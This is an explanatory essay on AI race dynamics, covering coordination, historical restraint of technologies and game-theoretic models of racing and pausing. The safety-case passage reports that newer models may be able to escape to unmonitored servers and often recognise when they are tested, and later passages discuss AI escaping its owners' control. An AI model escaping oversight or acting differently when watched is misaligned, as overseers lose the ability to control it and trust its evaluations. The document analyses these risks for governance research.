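People who favour coordination are prone to the opposite mistake. They see that an agreement would be good for everyone and then reason as though everyone had accepted it. Parfit warned in his 1988 draft that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". Glover gave an example from the nuclear standoff. A country that considers only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone, and its enemies might then destroy it.

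An ideal agreement can also be the wrong one to pursue. In another of Parfit's cases, floodwater has trapped ten miners in one of two shafts. The rescuers don't know which, and they can close only one of three gates. The first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save all ten. Likewise, a modest agreement that both governments would sign and keep may be better than a perfect one that they would probably refuse.

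The more people stand to lose if others don't join them, the more confident they need to be that others will. Drafting a treaty or developing inspection methods does little harm if the talks fail, so both can be worth doing even when success is unlikely. But closing the most careful laboratory could do real harm if a careless one takes its place. People who want one side to act first therefore need much better evidence that the others will follow, or a good argument that acting first is worthwhile even if the others don't.

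Such evidence is hardest to find between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a race to the bottom between them is difficult to control by regulation. Parfit likewise thought the problem of nuclear proliferation would be hard to solve without a world government. An agreement may still be possible, but anyone proposing one should be able to say which governments would join, why they would do so, and what to do if they refuse.

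### Who has to prove what

How much proof each side needs to provide depends on what is at stake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes between people who expect AI to give one actor dominance over all others, those who expect it to cause extinction, and those who expect it mainly to replace human workers.

If AI mainly replaces workers, advocates of a halt have to prove their case, because they want to forbid a useful technology with fairly ordinary risks. But advocates of a race can't claim an emergency in that case either, since a country that comes second can still use AI and won't have to obey the winner.

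If dominance is the main danger, people who want their own country to slow down have to show that its rivals will slow down too or that its lead is long enough to allow it. People who want to race have to show that they could control the system, and they owe other countries a further justification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between the claim that racing serves a nation's interests and the claim that it is morally right, which requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world. An Indian or a Brazilian has little reason to accept "better us than them" without evidence about how the winner would use its power.

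If extinction is a serious possibility, most of the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build the system. Parfit argued that nuclear engineers can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, especially if many components carry the same risk every day. The risks in the AI debate are far larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

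*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four arguments that a developer could use to meet this burden, and compares them with reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond. The developer could argue that the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, just as an infant couldn't steal the diamond; that the developer's restrictions would prevent one; that the AI is trustworthy enough not to cause one even if it could; or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe.

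When it appeared, the paper could say that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not do things like escape to an unmonitored server. The July attack on Hugging Face makes that harder to claim for the newest models, and it also counts against relying on restrictions. A developer that appeals to its model's good character has to explain how it knows the character is good, since models can often tell when they are being tested. An AI adviser would need its own safety case.

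Nobody knows which view of the stakes is right, so neither side can assume its own view when deciding who has the burden of proof. Someone who takes a small chance of extinction seriously should also take a small chance of lasting tyranny seriously. It seems fairest to ask for proof from whoever has the evidence. Developers know the most about their own models, so they should have to show that continuing is safe. A government that cites a rival's plans as its reason for racing presumably has intelligence about those plans, and should at least show that intelligence to the legislators who have to decide.

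## Whether powerful technologies have been held back before

Even if Washington and Beijing were each ready to stop developing AI when the other did, an agreement would achieve little if somebody always builds a technology this useful. This inevitability claim draws on the older idea of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and societies have to adapt. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* notes that people who make the claim like to compare their opponents to the weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century.

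To test the claim against history, it helps to separate stopping a technology from delaying or shaping it. Stopping it means that nobody builds or uses it, delaying it means that it arrives later than it otherwise would, and shaping it means allowing it only in certain forms or under certain rules. Pacing would delay AI, while Amodei's tests and audits would mainly shape it. A halt would have to stop superintelligence until the safety problem was solved, which could take decades.

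### Where competition forces the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, carefully defended determinism in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. Most scholars of technology then used the term only as a criticism. They had studied the history of particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found that people argued over designs and made choices that could have gone differently. Dafoe accepted this, but thought these scholars missed patterns that appear only over centuries, such as faster transport, stronger materials and greater use of energy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared them to scientists who know that wind makes ripples, and so dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises with the Moon.

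He attributes the long-run patterns to competition between groups. Most groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted firearms for about two centuries. He says they brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost, though some historians think Japan kept far more guns than this suggests. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen and its successors were learning everything they could about Western industry.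 The sea had protected Japan's choice to restrict guns until foreign ships became powerful enough to threaten the country.

The theory applies only when the technology gives its users a real advantage and rivals are strong enough and close enough to exploit it. The effect also appears over long periods and across whole societies, so it is little help in predicting what one company will do next year. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about national security still move governments. He adds that people adopt weapons without waiting to lose a war, because they try to foresee what would happen without them. A mistaken belief about what a rival would gain can therefore drive a government just as hard as a correct one.

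Applied to AI, the theory supports Bessent's claim that the United States can't safely pause while China continues. It gives much less support to the inevitability claim, because the pressure to adopt a technology starts only when some competitor goes ahead with it. The theory also doesn't imply that adopting a technology turns out well. Dafoe's thesis allowed for societies that win economic and military contests and then collapse because their environment can't sustain them. Competition could similarly spread an AI that eventually escapes everyone's control.

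### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks the pressure to build is weaker than people assume. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. That delay came from neglect, but she also lists technologies that people deliberately slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

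Grace also argues that this kind of restraint doesn't require a treaty. Different countries have often arrived at similar rules because their people had similar worries or copied each other. She writes that if an AI would probably destroy whoever built it, nobody has an economic incentive to build it, though somebody might still do so by mistake.

Her group has looked for what AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* calls resisted temptations, meaning cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

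- Geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most experiments. The scientific taboo on the subject lasted from 1974 to 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive. Safety oversight in the United States has raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
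- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but ethics boards and medical custom stood in the way.

These cases show that large benefits to society don't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. They are much weaker evidence about companies or governments that would get most of the benefit themselves, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more from an earlier vaccine, whereas OpenAI charges its customers directly. These technologies also wouldn't have given one country much power over another, so Dafoe's theory would also predict that people could choose freely whether to pursue them. A harder test would look at technologies that rivals had reason to fear.

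### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

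*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and both sides' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not regard any such proposal as fair. That is a serious problem for an AI agreement that, like Amodei's, would leave export controls in place. Soviet spies had also learned a good deal about the American bomb design, and a country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to agree to stay behind.

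The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire any, admitted inspectors and got access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a substitute for a bomb of their own.

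But the treaty did very little to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. A similar bargain on AI would let Washington and Beijing keep their most powerful systems and deny them to everyone else. It might prevent a lot of misuse, but it would do nothing about the danger that one of the two loses control of a system it has built.

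### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that administered the treaty, greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

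The United States lost fairly little by giving up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons too, so a substitute evidently wasn't enough to make a country stop. Secrecy made the difference, since a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. AI Impacts mentions the Soviet programme only in a footnote, as its best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider wrong. The programme deserves more attention because one side stopped while the other secretly went faster, which is the closest this history comes to what the competition argument predicts.

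The treaty still had some value, because most of its members appear to have kept their promise, and fewer programmes mean fewer accidents and thefts. But a leading power that relied on the treaty alone would have been badly wrong about its main rival for almost two decades.

### Scientists who restrained themselves

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments were still not to be done. In 1976 the US government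 turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it relaxed them over the next few years as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 companies were selling insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The Asilomar conference delayed most recombinant DNA research by months and shaped it for years. Few laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them depended on government grants, and they had little money at stake yet. The rules had no effect on Soviet weapons scientists, who were trying to use the same methods to make germs more dangerous.

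A ban on genetically modified children has lasted longer. By 2015 a cheap method called CRISPR had made it practical to edit human embryos, and an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until it was safe and society broadly agreed. Many countries already forbade it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Seven years after the announcement, nobody else had publicly claimed such a birth, although some American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

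The norm against creating gene-edited babies held even though many fertility clinics could have done the editing and no treaty covered the whole world. There is little incentive to break it, because most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. An army would gain nothing for at least eighteen years, until the children grew up. The norm didn't stop He Jiankui, who worked in secret, but it survived because his breach affected only a few children.

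### A harmful product with a replacement

The strongest example of a technology being stopped is CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty at first only cut CFC production but later ended it almost completely.

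Several things made phasing out CFCs easier than most kinds of restraint. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from the replacements. Treaty members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

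The discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about limits on CFCs, but the first restrictions came years earlier. Disasters also don't reliably produce sensible responses. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with these cases on the features that seem to have mattered. The judgements are rough.

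| Case | Military value | Producers | Visible to outsiders | Substitute | Visible disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | One, with a second close behind | Hardly | None | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Failed |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Very high | Few | Fairly, with inspectors | An ally's protection | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Slowed the spread of the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Many possible | Hardly | Nuclear weapons, for some countries | None before the treaty | One superpower stopped, the other cheated |
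| Recombinant DNA | Low at first | Few | Yes, through grants and journals | Safer experiments | None | Short delay, lasting rules |
| Edited babies | Low | Many possible | Hardly | Embryo testing | The births of 2018 | Mostly held |
| CFCs | Low | Few | Yes, in the air | Other chemicals | The ozone hole | Almost complete stop |
| Frontier AI | High | Few, with others close behind | Buildings, but not what runs in them | Specialised AI, for some tasks | The July 2026 attack, which killed nobody | Undecided |

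Military value seems to matter most in determining whether a technology is held back. People have restrained technologies of low military value without a disaster to prompt them, in one case even though many producers could have made the technology. Of the attempts to restrain technologies of high military value, only the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had much success, and it combined inspections with benefits for countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

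Governments want AI much as they want nuclear weapons, but only a few companies make it, as was the case with CFCs. More companies may soon be able to, because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Some uses of AI have substitutes, such as specialised systems that read hospital scans, but a company that wants an AI able to do any office job has no safer product to buy. The July attack alarmed many people in the industry, but scientists could not photograph and measure it year after year as they could the ozone hole.

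AI differs from these earlier technologies in ways that weaken the comparison. It is a general-purpose technology, as many of the critics Hatz cites point out, and a government that gave up anthrax weapons did not have to give up a large part of its economy. AI development would also be harder for outsiders to identify. AI Impacts observes that anyone who starts building a nuclear power plant in the United States is soon noticed, while a data centre that trains an AI may look just like one that updates a search engine.

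Rules about selling a product may also do less to slow AI. When countries stopped building nuclear reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them more cheaply, and the technology stagnated. But AI companies can keep improving a model by using it internally, even if they aren't allowed to release it.

The most worrying difference is that the world might not survive as much cheating on an AI ban. The ozone layer could recover despite some illegal CFCs, and nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided a nuclear war. If a single uncontrollable AI could cause a global catastrophe, as AI Impacts thinks possible, an AI ban as successful as any of these earlier efforts might still fail.

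Unlike a bomb, superintelligence might not obey its owner. This difference favours restraint, because a government convinced of it would see no military value in superintelligence, instead of the high value listed in the table.

### How a list of cases can mislead

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed or abandoned many strategically promising technologies that others at the time thought inevitable. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. Such a list can refute the claim that restraint never works, but it can't show how often restraint works unless somebody also counts the failed attempts. For example, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes how countries made rules for submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas around the turn of the twentieth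 century. They seem to have genuinely wanted these limits, but couldn't keep to them in wartime.

People who believe powerful technologies are inevitable make the opposite mistake. They look at the technologies that exist and overlook the ones nobody built, which are much harder to notice.

It's also easy to mistake a poor technology for a resisted one. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, perhaps more because of weak batteries than any decision by society. Grace wonders whether armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the weapons weren't very useful. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

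Secret violations also make restraint look more reliable than it is, especially where inspection is weakest. Someone who studied the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978, or restraint on creating gene-edited babies in October 2018, would probably have counted it as a success because the violations were still secret. The nuclear agreements are better documented but unusual. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other arms control since the Second World War.

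### Stopping, delaying and shaping

This history shows that the inevitability claim is false as a general rule, because people do leave valuable technologies unused, sometimes for decades. The claim could still hold for rival great powers, since none of these cases shows them jointly giving up a technology that both thought would decide who dominated the other. The Baruch Plan was the clearest attempt, and it failed. But one failed attempt, made at the start of the Cold War by a country that was ahead, can't show that every such attempt must fail.

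Powerful technologies have often been delayed. Some delays lasted months, as with recombinant DNA, while the taboo on geoengineering research lasted about thirty years. Thirty years is long enough for the halt the MIRI team has in mind, but geoengineering was a small field with little money in it. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo among researchers would work as well for AI, because AI is a huge industry in which many people have already built careers.

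The cases best support shaping. Laboratories still follow safety rules that descend from Asilomar, and nuclear inspectors still visit civilian reactors. Companies can accept similar measures for new AI models, such as testing, outside audits and waiting periods, without giving up the technology. However, Dafoe doubts how well anyone can steer technology in general. He told 80,000 Hours that a person has to identify two workable paths and predict the consequences of each. Safety rules require less foresight, but somebody still has to know which tests matter, and nobody yet knows that for superintelligence.

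Dafoe gives another reason for the MIRI team's worry that limits on training become harder to enforce over time. He argues that many AI ideas had to wait for cheap computing power, and that once it is available, almost any PhD student can try them.

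## When rational rivals race and when they hold back

Dafoe thinks competition pushes rivals to adopt any technology that would give one of them an advantage. Whether two particular rivals would race depends on what each stands to gain and lose, and game theory is the usual way to analyze this. A game has players, choices and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player likes each outcome. Rational players choose whatever gives them the highest average payoff, given what they expect the others to do. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

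Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each box.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant choice. The same goes for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

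This is the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s as a thought experiment about two captured criminals who can each betray the other or stay silent, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, says the claim that "if we don't build it, they will" has the same structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it, and warn that only the order of the payoffs means much.

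Trust doesn't help in this game, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone.

Now change one number, so that a country racing alone gets 3 instead of 5.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. A does best by restraining if B restrains and by racing if B races, so there are two equilibria. What A should do depends on p, the probability that B restrains:

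- Restraining gives A an average of 4p.
- Racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p.

Restraint is better for A when 4p is more than 2 + p, where p is the probability that B will restrain. This means p must be above two thirds. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will restrain, it will race, even though it would rather that neither did. So whether Beijing or Washington would keep its word matters a great deal in a stag hunt, though it hardly matters in a prisoner's dilemma.

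### How belief about the risk changes the game

If a country racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma has a probability q of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, worth −10 to that country, its average payoff is 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. This falls below 4, the payoff when both countries restrain, if q is more than one fifteenth, or about 7 percent. Above that level, A no longer wants to race against a country that restrains, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At two fifteenths, a lone racer's average payoff is exactly 3, as in the second table.

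The threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If its payoff is −100 instead of −10, the threshold falls to a risk of about 1 percent. People may therefore agree about the strategy but disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma because they assess the danger differently.

Each country acts on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose A puts the risk at 20 percent and B puts it at 2 percent. B expects a payoff of 4.7 if it races alone, so it races whatever A does. A can see this and races too, despite its alarm, because it expects 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. A worried government therefore has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival, even evidence that embarrasses its own companies.

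So far the example leaves out the harm that one country's catastrophe would do to the other. Suppose instead that a catastrophe costs both countries 10 and has the same probability, q, whether one races or both do. If B is racing, A gets −10q by restraining and 2 − 12q by racing. Racing is always better, because it gives A a chance at the prize without making a catastrophe more likely. A would hold back alone only if joining the race made a catastrophe much more likely. If B's racing alone carried a 10 percent risk, for instance, A would have to believe that its own entry would raise the risk above 25 percent. Fear of catastrophe can therefore give a country reason to keep an agreement to hold back, even if it would not hold back alone.

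### Why countries that prefer restraint may distrust each other

In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", whatever one country does to make itself safer makes others less safe. The others respond, and all may end up less secure than before. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem as a stag hunt. He thought it was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when countries can't tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

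Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, so Beijing can see the US lead as a means of attack even though Bessent calls it a defence. Victor Gao's explanation of China's ambitions in AI fits this pattern. The two governments can both speed up even if each is honest about its motives.

Jervis also pointed out that cooperation becomes easier if being cheated does less harm. If the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt rose from 0 to 1, a country would need to be only 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back, down from 67 percent. A country could reduce the harm by staying able to resume development quickly, or by detecting cheating sooner, which depends on verification.

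### How careful would racing teams be?

In the games above, each country either races or doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that every team races and asked how careful each would be. Many later models of AI races build on theirs.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than willingness to take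 risks.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning goes up by x/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains xse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it x/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, and that happens at

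s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader far in front can afford to be careful, much as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would be. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

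| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The race is also safer when skill counts for more. With two bitter rivals and public information, doubling µ, which measures how much skill counts, cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because teams that do know can see when taking a risk would help them win. If this were true of real companies, Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators in all of them might do harm.

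These percentages follow from assumptions that make racing attractive, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, the first AI built determines the whole outcome, and more safety always means less speed. Teams choose their safety level once, without seeing how the others respond, and can't stop or make an agreement. A disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory, so at e = 1 a team that expects to lose can't make its outcome worse by cutting safety.

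It's also unclear what number to use for n. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were far from the frontier, and a team with little chance of winning puts little pressure on the leaders. The model can't easily represent this because it draws every team's capability from the same range.

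### What happens if disaster is worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped the assumption that a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. When the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state, where C can be any size.

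Take two equally matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If one pauses and the other races, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 percent. Working through their formulas gives three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

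So if both states think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, they could keep an agreement, but neither would be likely to stop on its own.

The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader is then willing to pause alone once C passes about 1.4, because it is likely to win even without racing. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. This suggests that if export controls lengthened the American lead, they would make the United States more willing to pause but China less willing.

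The model favors pausing more than it first appears to. In its formulas, two states that pause still finish the race, and the winner's AI is certain to be safe. A state that expects to win would value a permanent halt less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. The model requires both rivals to hold this view, but most of the evidence comes from the United States and its allies. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

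Other recent models reach different conclusions largely because they treat the catastrophe differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone puts as little as possible into alignment. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out catastrophe, so a country that slows down alone always loses. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one, but that justification weakens as AI improves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, allows for different beliefs about costs and timing, and its model can produce a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,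 2026), also from RAND, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the game includes risks that build up over time.

### What happens if rivals can watch each other

Real companies can speed up or slow down every week in response to each other, rather than choosing a safety level once and waiting to see who wins. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this with two firms that care only about profit, to find out when such firms would slow down without a government forcing them. They published the paper less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

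At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard h, a summary of how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold onwards:

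- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a hazard smaller than that is worth accepting even for the two firms jointly. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α in growth, because its rival still harms it just as much. For hazards in the middle range, the firms are in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival never slows down would end up only about 1.5 percent worse off by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to make it race.

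Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's progress. They suppose that a firm can hide its progress for a time L before deploying a model. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If L is too long, pacing in the middle range breaks down. Secrecy is harmful here because each firm paces only as long as it can see that the other does too. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, nobody could respond to what they learned, so learning more could only make risks more tempting. The newer model is closer to how AI companies behave. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators from METR as one way to shorten L.

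In the model, firms that wait to slow down may lose the chance to do so. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, even if pacing was possible earlier, because it would have to stand still for too long while safety caught up. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. People who think alignment researchers need more capable models would dispute that, as would those who think companies could speed up safety by spending more on alignment.

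*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its model of two rivals who may rush ahead despite a danger to both, and lists it as a limitation. An extension lets the rivals choose how much to invest in safety research. A rival that invests more has better reason to believe its own AI would be safe, so it has more to gain by building it first. The paper calls this problem the Saviour's Trap. It fits the worry about Anthropic, whose confidence in its own care is part of its reason for staying at the frontier.

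### How people play

All these models assume that the players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested real people, who could choose to develop safely or to go faster by being unsafe. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so unsafe play by one could provoke it in the other.

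*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game of this kind. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. After nine rounds, a company that always made unsafe moves would be 4.5 steps ahead of one that always made safe moves. But each unsafe move makes it more likely that the company will lose everything at the end, including the prize. Frontier language models playing the game tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more.

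The danger in this game falls only on the company that takes the risk, as it does in the main version of an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019). This assumption is reasonable for a faulty product that bankrupts its maker, but an uncontrolled AI would harm careful companies too. Participants in an experiment also aren't responsible for a country's survival. Still, the finding about people who fall behind agrees with the Subversion case, and it suggests watching the follower at least as closely as the leader.

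### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The following month, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept race supporters' beliefs that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

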